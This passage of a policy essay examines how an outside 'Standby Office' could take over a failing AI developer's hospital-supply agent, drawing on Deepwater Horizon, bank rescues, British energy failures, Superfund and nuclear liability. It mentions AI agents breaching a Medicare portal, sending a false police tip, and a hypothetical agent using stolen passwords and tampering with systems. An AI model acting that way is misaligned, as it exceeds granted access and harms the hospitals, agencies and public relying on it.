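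In early May, engineers from three national laboratories began helping, and on 10 May President Obama told Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, to assemble a scientific team. Many of these scientists and engineers first had to learn deepwater petroleum engineering, and they had no formal place in the chain of command. The laboratory engineers worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters and the regulators on the third, and one regulator who was there for more than two months never dealt with the engineers. BP answered questions but volunteered little, so officials had to know what to ask for. They had no formal process for requesting data until mid-June. Serious oversight of BP's plans began only in late May, about five weeks after the explosion.

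The government did help while leaving BP in charge. Chu proposed using gamma rays to see inside the blowout preventer, and the interior secretary insisted on a second relief well in case the first failed. A relief well meets the damaged well deep underground so that engineers can plug it. Experts considered it the only reliable remedy, but drilling one takes months. An outside party that can't take over the work may still be able to make the people doing it start a backup.

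BP prepared later remedies while it was still trying earlier ones. It began considering the dome on 25 April and started drilling the first relief well on 2 May, but did not conclude until 7 May that the possibility of closing the preventer was "essentially exhausted". The Standby Office would lose the time that BP saved by working in parallel if it applied its exhaustion condition to preparation as well as to the takeover.

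In September, Allen told the commission that an independent third party should oversee future containment and cleanup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil spill response chief calls for third party to manage future disasters* (2010). He argued that the public had mistrusted how both BP and the government handled the spill. Independence might have made BP's estimates easier to challenge, but a third party created during the emergency would have had to learn petroleum engineering too.

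### Keeping a rescue in storage

A capping stack, a heavy assembly of valves lowered onto the well, finally stopped the oil. BP had to develop its containment equipment during the spill because the industry had not done so beforehand. Grossman (2011) quotes the commission's finding that companies had failed to match their investment in production with investment in safety and containment.

In response, the industry formally established the Marine Well Containment Company in December 2010. Offshore Engineer's *The evolution and advancement of the capping stack* reports that it had ten members by 2013 and that other companies could pay for access for a single well. Its members have invested more than $1 billion, according to World Oil's *Offshore in depth*, which also describes a second consortium, HWCG. By 2016 the two consortia had five capping stacks in the Gulf region, three of them in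 the Marine Well Containment Company's system, according to *Subsea Capping Stack Technology Requirements* (2016) from the US offshore drilling regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

Companies also had to arrange access to containment equipment before they drilled. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar Directs Deepwater Oil and Gas Containment Exercise* explains that BSEE required this equipment for deepwater wells with blowout preventers on the sea floor. By the end of August 2013, BSEE had approved 119 drilling permits that cited the containment company's system.

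The first full-scale test came in July 2012, without warning. Marty Massey, the company's chief executive, recalled in E&P that he got a call saying the regulators wanted to see him and were already downstairs. Crews took a 100-ton stack nearly 200 miles out to sea, lowered it through almost 7,000 feet of water onto a simulated wellhead and pressurised it. They had to work around a problem with the mats under a unit that supplied hydraulic fluid, but BSEE reported no critical failures.

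BSEE (2023) announced two more successful drills in May 2023. Based on the times in WorkBoat's *BSEE oversees two capping stack drills in the Gulf of Mexico*, the operator BOE finished in just under 88 hours and Chevron in about 110. Hartley reports in *Chevron’s successful deployment of a capping stack in the Gulf of Mexico* that Chevron installed the containment company's stack more than 500 miles from the company's shore base.

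A few days is much better than 87, but the drills were easier than a real blowout because a simulated wellhead has no oil pouring out of it and no wreckage around it. E&P described the system as never used before the 2012 test. That test and the 2023 drills were all simulations. They are good evidence that crews can fetch and connect the equipment quickly, but weaker evidence that it would close a badly damaged well. The best evidence for that is still Macondo, where a similar stack worked.

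The arrangement is only partly a last-resort promise, because the company responsible for the well can use the shared equipment without first failing on its own. In the drills, BSEE required BOE and Chevron to deploy the stacks themselves. Developers could share a fallback system for hospitals on the same terms, and a regulator could require proof of access before anyone launched an agent in a hospital. The containment company keeps adapters for different well designs, and the fallback system would need the equivalent for different hospitals' software. But developers replace their models every few months, and a connection that worked in one drill might fail after the next update, so each major change would require a new drill.

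### Agreeing on access in advance

Equipment is of little use if its owner can't get to the problem. Banks that finance large building projects deal with this through step-in rights. Suppose they lend $400 million to a company created solely to build and run a hospital for a public authority. The authority's payments are the company's only income, so the banks could lose most of their money if the authority cancelled the contract. Before lending, they therefore often sign an agreement directly with the authority. The terms vary, but typically work like this:

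1. The authority must warn the banks before it cancels and tell them what has gone wrong.
2. It then has to wait for a fixed period while the banks decide what to do.
3. The banks may appoint a representative, who takes on the company's duties alongside it.
4. The representative can fix the problem and leave, or the banks can transfer the contract to a replacement operator. The authority can refuse the replacement only for reasons in the agreement, such as a lack of money or technical skill.

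The banks have the right to step in but don't have to. The Standby Office has promised to help, but it has no right to enter Marlow's systems. Marlow could grant that right when it sells its first agent, while it still wants customers' trust. During a failure, its lawyers would have good reasons to hesitate, such as protecting trade secrets and the hospitals' confidential data.

The office would need consent from others besides Marlow. Banks often get such consent from a project's builder and maintenance contractor, so that those firms keep working for whoever takes over. Marlow probably rents its computers from a cloud provider, and it may license part of its software. If either supplier can end its contract when Marlow runs into trouble, the office might be unable to get the agent's logs when it steps in. The hospitals would also have to agree in advance to let the replacement system use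 their data and send orders in their name.

Many firms know how to run a hospital building, so a new manager can take one over fairly easily, but few firms could take over an unfamiliar AI model. Step-in rights would let the outside party begin on the first day, but it would still have to find people who knew how to run the model.

### Finding out that something is wrong

An outside party can't use a right of access until it learns of the problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. In July Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site, and it took two months for anyone to detect and report it. The direct harm in both cases seems to have been small. But a ninety-day cure period that began with the Medicare breach could have run out before the government learned of the breach.

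Such a delay can happen because the developer doesn't notice an incident or doesn't tell anyone about it. A duty to report promptly deals only with the second cause. To deal with the first, somebody has to search the agent's records, including its intermediate steps. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a huge mistake in the process. Someone who checked only the booking would miss it. Similarly, a hospital that receives its medicines on time would not know that Marlow's agent had used a stolen password to order them.

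Outside auditors could do some of this searching. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

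These dates implement the voluntary accord of 29 September, not an executive order. President Trump issued two executive orders that day, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that one replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use and the other concerned a government website. The one-page accord contains the promise to use auditors.

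Under the accord, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The findings go to an independent committee of the developer's board. If an auditor found that Marlow's monitoring had missed forty trespasses, the accord would give the Standby Office no right to be told.

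The accord could still improve readiness, because an auditor that already knew the system could brief a rescuer within hours. This would work only if the contract required the auditor to warn the office and protected it from dismissal for doing so. According to the Associated Press, the big developers can currently limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the accord.

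### The people who would be sent

In the United States, the public body closest to this work is a small Commerce Department division that tests new AI models. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 a former White House staffer wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that senior officials had fired the division's new director, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days. The rest of the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's Mythos model, and could not even communicate with other agencies.

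MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports, citing the Washington Post, that the first director, Collin Burns, lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A body that judges developers has good reason to worry about divided loyalties, but most people who know how to repair frontier models learned to do it at frontier developers. The regulators in Houston had a similar problem because the oil industry employed most of the experts and paid much better.

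By November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reports. The head of its parent institute was also its acting director. Former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had described a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear political influence over the center's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Closeness to the president might speed up the order to begin a rescue, but it would do less for public confidence in a finding that a favoured company had failed.

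The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. At a House hearing in July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said it needed more resources to recruit experts, who could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested temporary tours of duty. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give the center $20 million a year, thought it needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

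If each of the Standby Office's thirty engineers cost $500,000 a year in pay and support, the team would cost $15 million a year, one and a half times the center's whole budget. The center's job is to test models, and someone who can show that an agent misuses passwords can't necessarily stop it from doing so. The center would need different staff to do both.

One team may also not be enough. Suppose the office covers ten developers, each with a 0.1 chance of needing a rescue in a given year, the same chance as a developer that makes a serious effort has in the earlier game. If their failures are independent, two or more will need help in about 26 percent of years. The calls may come months apart, but they could come together if several companies build their agents on the same model. Part-time reservists would help with the second call if they had practised on the systems beforehand.

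### What the engineers would need from Marlow

The engineers first need logs that record each instruction the agent received, each tool it used, each password it tried and each change Marlow made to the model or its filters. If Marlow deletes its logs after sixty days, engineers who arrive in mid-June will find no records from before mid-April and will miss the first failures. They also need an accurate description of how the system fits together, or they may repeat the mistake with the blowout preventer.

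The engineers can block particular actions without the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but they need the weights to retrain it. They would also need earlier saved versions, the training data and the software that runs the model. Handing all of this over is risky because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without Marlow's safeguards. It would usually be safer for the engineers to work on Marlow's computers, under Marlow's security rules. That would not be possible if the agent had tampered with those computers, so the office also needs its own isolated computers to run a copy of the model.

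The equipment therefore includes enough computing power for the engineers to test and retrain the model while the replacement system serves customers. Suppose Marlow's customers send the agent two million tasks a day and the replacement can handle 500,000. Somebody has to decide which quarter of the tasks matters most. If the office ranks the tasks in advance, medicines for intensive care can go ahead of office furniture. Otherwise, the available capacity will probably go to the customers who telephone first.

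Marlow's staff may be the hardest thing to secure. The notes and logs won't show why an engineer chose one filter over another, and the people who know may leave once the company looks likely to fail. Marlow could agree in advance to name ten people who would stay available for three months, and the office would pay them a bonus for doing so. They might steer the newcomers towards the fixes they had always favoured, but pairing each of them with an outside engineer would at least mean that someone questioned their reasons.

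After switching off a misbehaving agent, the office would still need to keep deliveries moving. Hospitals that have used the agent for two years may no longer have staff who can order supplies by hand, and each will have connected the agent to its own software slightly differently. The office would need a tested connection to every critical customer and separate passwords for the agent's replacement. Hospitals should also be able to cancel the agent's passwords without waiting for Marlow or the office.

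### Who would do what

Published government plans leave much of this unspecified. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the center and its parent institute to work with industry on AI standards and portable equipment for incident-response teams. It also called for the government's cybersecurity playbooks to cover AI systems. These preparations would be useful, but the plan did not specify who would keep a failing developer's customers supplied. The 2026 accord leaves every repair to the developer.

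A plan for Marlow could fit on a page, provided that everyone named in it had agreed to their part beforehand.

| When | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Marlow | Describes the system, signs the access agreements and takes part in a drill |
| First hour | Hospitals and their banks | Cancel the agent's passwords and payment permissions |
| First day | Marlow | Preserves all logs, stops changing the model and calls in the ten named staff |
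| Days 1 to 4 | Standby Office | Connects the replacement, starting with medicines |
| From day 2 | Engineers from both | Look for the cause |
| Before the agent returns | Independent evaluator | Tests the repair and reports to the office |

The four days for connecting customers are a guess based on the capping stack drills, and only a drill could show whether they are realistic. The drill should be unannounced, like BSEE's visit to the containment company, and should use the current version of the agent and a few real hospitals. Staff should stand by to process orders by hand if the replacement fails.

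Every step after the first needs money at short notice. BP's teams had effectively unlimited money. One contractor recalled that BP would buy a machine shop if the teams needed something from it and could not jump the queue. A public office that has to invite bids for computing power would lose weeks, so its director needs a sum to spend immediately and account for later.

Readiness also costs money in years when nothing happens, which is when a government is most tempted to cut it. In the earlier game, each rescue brings a net gain of $70 million. If a developer needs rescuing once every ten years, being ready is worth up to $7 million a year. Ten such developers would justify up to $70 million a year if the office could handle every rescue, and somewhat less if it could handle only one at a time.

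## How rescue changes effort in banking, energy and pollution

In the earlier game, a developer that expected a free rescue stopped making an effort. For decades, outside parties have been ready to step in when banks, British energy suppliers or American polluters fail. These cases give some idea of when firms stop trying and what keeps them trying.

### Lending in a panic

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so even a sound one can't repay everybody at once. If depositors expect others to withdraw, each has a reason to withdraw first. A central bank can stop such a run by lending the bank cash until the panic passes, a role economists call lender of last resort. The journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic rule for these loans in *Lombard Street* (1873), which is that central banks should lend freely, on good security, at a high interest rate.

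The central bank's high rate has the same effect as an exhaustion condition, which would require banks to try other lenders first. If sound banks normally lend to one another at 3 percent and the central bank charges 5, nobody borrows from the central bank in an ordinary week. In a panic, other lenders ask for 9 percent or refuse to lend, so the banks turn to the central bank without having to prove that they tried elsewhere.

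The security protects the central bank and helps it distinguish a bank that is short of cash but has sound loans to pledge from one whose loans have gone bad. The second has little to pledge and gets no help. In 1866 the Bank of England refused to save Overend, Gurney, a London finance house that had lent badly, but it lent heavily to other firms. People often call the run on Northern Rock in 2007 the first on a British bank since then. That is a good record for Bagehot's approach, but mergers into a few large banks over those years probably also made British banks sturdier.

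A high rate can also deter banks from borrowing when they should. In 2007 many American banks avoided the Federal Reserve's lending window because they feared that investors would see borrowing as a sign of weakness. The Fed began auctioning loans to many banks at once so that no single borrower stood out. Marlow would have a similar reason to keep quiet about a failure, regardless of the size of the bill.

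Central banks have also tried to keep banks careful by not saying in advance which ones they would save, a practice called constructive ambiguity. In the game, the developer still makes an effort if it thinks the chance of a free rescue is below one third. A small bank may well think its chance is that low, but a very large one won't, because everyone can see how much damage its collapse would do. Ambiguity therefore has the least effect on the banks whose collapse would do the most damage, and a developer whose agent supplies several hundred hospitals looks more like a large bank than a small one.

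Ambiguity also leaves creditors guessing whether a rescue will come. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. In September the American authorities let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and a day later the Fed agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Lehman's creditors had some reason to expect help, and the panic after its bankruptcy hurt institutions that had been careful. The hospitals might be worse off not knowing whether the Standby Office would come than knowing that it wouldn't, because if they knew it wouldn't, they would at least keep their own backup.

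### A promise that nobody called on

Governments can suffer something like a bank run too. In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Italy or Spain might leave the euro and repay its debts in a weaker currency. They demanded higher interest, which made the debts harder to repay and increased investors' fears. The European Central Bank responded with a programme, Outright Monetary Transactions, to buy the bonds of a government in trouble.

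On 26 July 2012, the president of the European Central Bank, Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. On 2 August he said it might buy government bonds, and on 6 September the bank announced the terms. It set no limit in advance on how much it would buy, concentrated on bonds with up to three years left to run, and claimed no right to be repaid before other lenders. Before the bank would buy its bonds, a government had to enter a European rescue programme and carry out the reforms attached to it.

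*The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014) measured how interest rates on government bonds moved on the day of each announcement and the day after. It allowed for surprises in 151 kinds of economic news that might have moved rates on the same days. The table gives the change in two-year rates, in percentage points.

| Announcement | Italy | Spain |
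|---|---|---|
| 26 July: "whatever it takes" | −0.88 | −0.99 |
| 2 August: the bank may buy bonds | −0.69 | −0.88 |
| 6 September: the terms | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | −1.75 | −2.09 |

Ten-year rates fell by less, 0.69 percentage points in Italy and 0.97 in Spain, as expected from a promise about short-term bonds. Two-year rates in Germany and France barely changed. Assuming that the fall in two-year rates lasted three years, Altavilla and colleagues estimated that the promise would eventually raise output in Italy and Spain by roughly 1.5 to 2 percent, and they put the chance that the effect was positive at about 80 percent.

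Altavilla and Lenza worked for the European Central Bank, which had an interest in the answer. However, the fall in rates doesn't depend on their adjustments for other news. Without them, it is 1.99 percentage points in Italy and 2.34 in Spain. The fall lasted at least a few days, since measuring over five days instead of two barely changes the Italian estimate and raises the Spanish one. The effect on output is much less certain because it comes from a model.

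No government ever asked for the help, but a promise can work without being used. Suppose a government has to renew debts of 100 and can afford interest of 4 a year but not 8. If lenders expect it to repay, they ask for 4 and it repays. If they expect it to default, they ask for 8 and it defaults. Either belief proves correct. Once a central bank that can create money promises to buy the bonds at a price that keeps interest near 4, lenders have no reason to demand 8, and the central bank may not have to buy anything.

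About nine tenths of the fall in two-year rates came before the bank published its terms. Draghi had indicated in August that help would come with conditions, but about half the fall came in July, before he said so. Investors seem to have cared mostly about whether the bank would act. No government applied for help, so we don't know whether the bank would have refused one that rejected the reforms while its borrowing costs soared. The study measured interest rates and output, so it doesn't settle whether the promise weakened reform. Cheaper borrowing may have given governments time to change their economies or made change seem less urgent.

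Part of this could apply to Marlow. If hospitals fear that the agent will stop working, they may all leave at once, and Marlow could run out of money to repair it. A believable promise to keep deliveries going might prevent that without costing anything. But a promise won't stop the agent from using stolen passwords, because the cause of that problem is in the software and not in people's fear, which is what the European promise removed.

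### Britain's supplier of last resort

Households are closer to Marlow's hospitals than bondholders are, because they need a service to continue. British energy suppliers buy gas and electricity on wholesale markets and sell them to homes. They generally own neither the pipes nor the wires, so the heating can stay on when one of them goes bankrupt, provided that somebody else buys the energy. According to the National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* (2022), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the rescue works like this:

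1. Ofgem, the energy regulator, appoints another company as the "supplier of last resort" for the failed company's customers.
2. The new supplier serves them at no more than the legal price cap. Their credit balances, money they had paid in advance, are safe.
3. It asks Ofgem to approve its claim for reasonable extra costs.
4. The companies that run the gas and electricity networks pay the claim and recover the money through household bills across the country.

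Wholesale gas prices rose nearly sixfold during 2021, and 29 British energy suppliers failed between July 2021 and May 2022. Ofgem, the regulator, moved 2.4 million customers of 28 suppliers to new companies. The government paid an administrator to keep the largest failed supplier, Bulb, running for its 1.6 million customers. Fewer than 100 households contacted the charity Citizens Advice because they had lost their supply before a new company took over. This is about as good a result for continuity of service as a last-resort promise could produce.

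Moving failed suppliers' customers to new suppliers was expensive, though. In mid-2022 Ofgem's best estimate of the cost, excluding Bulb, was £2.7 billion, or about £94 per household customer and roughly £1,100 for each customer moved. Nearly £2 billion covered wholesale energy that cost more than the new suppliers could charge under the price cap. Another £217 million covered credit balances, and £296 million replaced payments that failed suppliers had missed to renewable energy schemes. The government spent £0.9 billion on Bulb in 2021–22 and budgeted £1 billion for the following year, although it could offset some of this by selling the company and recover the rest through a levy.

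Many of the suppliers had been weak for years. Suppose the owners of a small supplier put in £1 million, and the supplier promises customers a fixed price for the coming year. It could hedge by agreeing now on the price of the energy it will buy later. If it doesn't, it gains £10 million if prices fall and loses £30 million if prices rise. At even odds, that gamble loses £10 million on average. But the owners can't lose more than their £1 million, so the gamble is worth £4.5 million to them.

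This problem comes from limited liability and would exist without any rescue. The rescue probably made it worse, because customers could choose the cheapest supplier without worrying that it might fail. Suppliers could also fund themselves with money they owed to others, such as customers' credit balances and the renewable energy payments, which they collected all year and handed over once a year. Some could even gain from failing. If a bankrupt supplier had hedged, the value of its cheap energy contracts went to its creditors, and then to its shareholders if anything was left. The supplier that took over its customers had to buy energy at the current price and pass the extra cost on to every household.

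Ofgem's consultants, Oxera, found that all the failed energy suppliers in their sample had debts greater than their assets. The National Audit Office examined administrators' reports on 24 of the failures and found that 17 mentioned insufficient hedging. It concluded that Ofgem's approach to licensing and monitoring, combined with the rescue process, effectively left shareholders with nothing to lose.

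That diagnosis was made afterwards, and there is no similar market without a rescue to compare it with. The dates also suggest that the promise alone didn't attract weak companies. Ofgem set out the process in 2001, but Britain had only 12 domestic suppliers at the end of 2010. The number then rose to 70 by mid-2018. Over the years Ofgem had stopped asking applicants about their business model, working capital and financial viability, and it did not require shareholders to commit their own money. Ofgem wanted competition, and the new companies provided some. Many households paid less before 2021 than they would have without these companies, which offsets part of the later bill, though the households that saved were not always the ones that paid it.

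Ofgem noticed the danger in 2018 but acted slowly. It began assessing applicants more carefully in July 2019, but all seven companies that entered the household market after that used licences issued before the change. Tighter rules for existing suppliers came only in January 2021, months before the failures began. It's much easier to ask owners for capital before their company has customers, because asking afterwards may itself cause the company to fail.

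### Making polluters pay

American law gives polluters much more to lose. The Superfund law of 1980 created a fund for cleaning up hazardous waste and made a wide range of parties liable for the cost, including past and present owners of a site and the companies that produced the waste. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) explains that courts treat this liability as strict, joint and several, and retroactive. A company can be liable without having been careless, the government can make one company pay the whole cost, and the law covers waste dumped before 1980. The fund pays when the responsible parties have vanished or have no money.

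Suppose a closed factory has left solvents in the ground. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can notify the companies responsible and invite them to negotiate, and they then have 60 days to make an offer. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the agency generally may not start a study of the site for 90 days after the notice, or start the clean-up for 120 days. It can go ahead sooner if it receives no good-faith offer within the 60 days, and it can act at any time against a significant threat to health or the environment.

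If the companies don't make a good-faith offer, the agency can clean up the site and charge them, or order them to do the work, according to EPA's *Negotiating Superfund Settlements*. Under the U.S. Code, a company that defies an order without sufficient cause may have to pay damages of one to three times what its refusal cost the fund, on top of the cost itself. A federal appeals court confirmed that the damages are additional in a case that ELR's *United States v. Parsons* (1991) summarises, so a company that refused to do the $10 million clean-up could owe $40 million.

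As with a demand guarantee, the companies generally have to obey an order before they can dispute it or its cost, unless the government takes them to court first. Congress made this rule explicit in 1986. GAO's *Superfund* (1994) cites Justice Department and EPA lawyers who reported that legal challenges had delayed only three clean-ups since then.

Most companies settle. GAO's *Superfund* (2009) reports that 80 percent of the enforcement actions EPA had completed up to 2007 ended in agreements. Companies agreed to repay the agency more often than they agreed to do the work, but their promises of work were worth more in total. In testimony to Congress, Probst (2018) reported that responsible parties had led between 32 and 77 percent of new clean-up projects each year since fiscal 2000. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* lists 50 settlements and 3 orders.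 Since 1980, companies and others have committed $44.2 billion to clean-ups and $8.3 billion to repaying the agency. The threat of heavy damages, which the government hardly ever has to carry out, probably explains some of this willingness to settle.

The law has been less successful at making clean-ups fast. In 1994 GAO found little difference in speed between work that companies paid for and work that the fund paid for. Companies took about five months longer to study a site, while the fund's contractors took about five months longer to build the remedy. Both usually missed the agency's targets. Sites with solvent owners may differ from those without them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who pays.

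However, the slower studies fit an economic argument. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (1998), in *Information Asymmetries, Uncertainties, and Cleanup Delays at Superfund Sites*, examined why companies might gain from delay even without a lawsuit. One reason is that, after discounting, a bill due in five years costs less than the same bill due today. Their related model shows how companies can put off the clean-up by investigating a site more than necessary. Marlow could likewise keep looking for the cause of its agent's behaviour long after it knew enough to act.

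The 60-day and 120-day limits cover only negotiation, and the work itself can take many years. Of the 813 sites that EPA listed before 1987, 150 were still at the study stage in September 1993, including nine where the study hadn't begun. *A Landowner Walks into a Bar* (2021), citing GAO, puts the average clean-up at 10.1 years, excluding megasites. Limited funding contributed to the delays. Gómez (2025), in *Superfund*, told the Senate that the programme's annual appropriations fell from about $2.6 billion in 1999 to $537 million in 2024, although $1.44 billion from revived taxes was also available that year. He also listed technical complexity, newly discovered contamination and a lack of responsible parties among the causes.

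These figures do not show whether companies now handle waste more carefully. Much of the pollution happened before the law existed, so the law could not have influenced it. Superfund is therefore good evidence that a large bill and a short negotiation can make companies cooperate after a failure, but weak evidence about how hard they try to prevent one.

### Price, capital and control

The arrangements differ most in what they take from the party in trouble.

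| Arrangement | Price of rescue | Required beforehand | Ownership and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank loan under Bagehot's rule | High interest | Good security; today also minimum capital | Owners keep a bank that repays |
| Outright Monetary Transactions | A reform programme | No capital | The government stays in office but gives up some control over policy |
| Supplier of last resort | A levy on households, not on the owners | Little or no capital before the 2021 reforms | Owners lose the customers and usually the company |
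| Superfund | The full cost, or up to four times that for defying an order | No deposit before negotiation | Companies keep their business, but the agency chooses the remedy |

British owners took large risks even though failure meant losing their companies, because they had invested so little in them. Losing ownership is a penalty only if the company is worth something to its owners. Similarly, a high price for rescue is a weak penalty if nobody can pay it, which is why the Superfund law also makes companies liable for others' shares. Both penalties work better when owners put in capital at the start. Capital doesn't guarantee prudence, and supervisors still have to measure it honestly, as the record of prompt corrective action in American banks showed.

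This supports asking Marlow for a deposit before the first hospital connects to the agent, and for more as other hospitals connect. Insurance might also work, if insurers will sell it and charge careless developers more. Either would need to be protected from Marlow's other creditors, or the money could disappear in a bankruptcy, as the value of the energy suppliers' hedges did.

Requiring a company to obey first and dispute later would also work well for some orders to AI developers. Marlow could hand over its logs or cut off the agent's access to payments, then ask a court for compensation if the order was unjustified. It is less clear that joint liability would work well. If Marlow's cloud provider and the company that licensed software to it could be made to help pay for a rescue, they might watch Marlow more closely, but they might also refuse to deal with small developers. Congress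 later exempted some lenders, recyclers and buyers of contaminated land from Superfund liability, partly because the fear of enormous bills was discouraging useful business.

The energy rescue depended on every supplier selling the same product. A household can change supplier without replacing its boiler, but a hospital that changes AI developer needs a new connection for each agent. Even in energy, technical constraints made it impossible to divide Bulb's customers among several suppliers. The Standby Office should expect more trouble than Ofgem had, and it can't assume that other developers will have room for several hundred hospitals at short notice.

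### When money can't repair the fault

A central bank can create money and lend it within hours, and that money meets the bank's need. Engineers can reach Marlow just as quickly and find that nobody knows how to fix the fault. Marlow also has no obvious equivalent to a bank's good collateral. A bank's sound loans keep most of their value if the bank fails, but a model that misuses passwords may be worth very little, and Marlow could not pledge any document that would prove its agent can be repaired.

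Even an unreliable rescue can discourage a developer's effort. In the game, if a free rescue works with probability *w* and the developer bears its loss of 30 whenever the rescue fails, effort is worthwhile for the developer only if *w* is below one third. The outside party has reason to attempt the rescue only if *w* is above 0.3. So in almost every case where a rescue is worth attempting, expecting it is enough to make the developer stop trying.

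Suppose the rescue works half the time. The developer then expects to lose 11.5 if it makes the effort and 9 if it doesn't, so it makes no effort and fails with probability 0.6. Each failure costs the outside party 30 for the attempt and the public 50 on average, because half the attempts fail. Their combined expected cost is 48, compared with 18 for a reliable rescue that is free to the developer and 10 with no rescue.

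A charge can still restore the effort, but it must be lower, because a rescue that may fail is worth less to the developer. If the charge is due whether or not the rescue succeeds, it must be between 5 and 15 instead of between 20 and 30.

The Standby Office could also promise only to switch off Marlow's agent and keep medicines moving by other means. Drills can show whether it is able to do that, but it can't know in advance that it will be able to repair the agent. Marlow would then be unable to sell the agent until it had found the fault itself, which would give it a strong reason to look for the fault early.

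## Financial backstops proposed for AI disasters

Switching off Marlow's agent would prevent further damage, but somebody would still have to pay for the damage already done. If the agent had emptied suppliers' accounts and delayed deliveries to intensive-care wards, the victims could sue Marlow, but they might find that its debts exceeded its assets. Lawyers and insurers have proposed ways to make others pay the rest, including Marlow's rivals, an insurer owned jointly by developers, and the government.

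### A loss larger than the company

Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses these figures to suggest what an AI disaster might cost if, for example, somebody used a model to attack infrastructure or spread a virus. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages it owes.

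Press reports before Anthropic's planned share sale in 2026 put its value near $2 trillion, enough on paper to pay for a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina. But its shares would fall if its model caused the disaster, and its suppliers would also want to be paid. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and can't cancel most of it.

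Available insurance falls far short of covering an AI disaster. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models that pays at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Hurricane Katrina did 2,500 times that much damage. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sold it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

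The gap also weakens a developer's reasons to prevent a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost $1,000 billion and the developer responsible could pay only $100 billion. A precaution costing $2 billion would lower the chance of the disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. This would reduce the expected damage by $10 billion, so the precaution is well worth taking. But it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $1 billion, so the developer has no financial reason to take it. The developer would have a financial reason only if it had more than $200 billion at stake.

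### Paying in order after a nuclear accident

The closest existing model of outside parties paying in order is the Price-Anderson Act, an American law of 1957 on nuclear accidents. For a large reactor, it works like this:

1. The operator must buy as much private insurance as it can get, currently $500 million for each site.
2. If the claims exceed that, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs. With about 95 reactors, this raises roughly $15 billion.
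3. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing more, apart from a small surcharge for legal costs. The Act commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but sets no money aside.

Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than about $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying the full sum would take more than six years. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. No accident has required money from the second layer, so the promises of the other operators and of Congress remain untested.

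In 1957 insurers would provide only $60 million of coverage for a nuclear accident, so the government promised up to $500 million for losses above that. Amendments in 1975 began to replace that promise with payments from reactor operators. A public backstop can therefore be temporary if the industry grows enough to replace it.

Under the Act, nobody has to show that the operator has run out of money before the others pay, and the limit on liability protects whatever the operator has left. This makes compensation simpler but gives the operator less to lose. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that such a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes. Detailed safety rules make up for some of the lost incentive at nuclear plants, but Weil doubts that any regulator could write equally reliable rules for frontier AI.

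AI also has far fewer companies to share the cost. Five developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise the same $15 billion as the operators. If each developer's liability were capped at that amount, the $2 billion precaution would save the developer that took it only $30 million on average. The developers might also struggle to pay, since a disaster at one would probably make investors pull out of the others.

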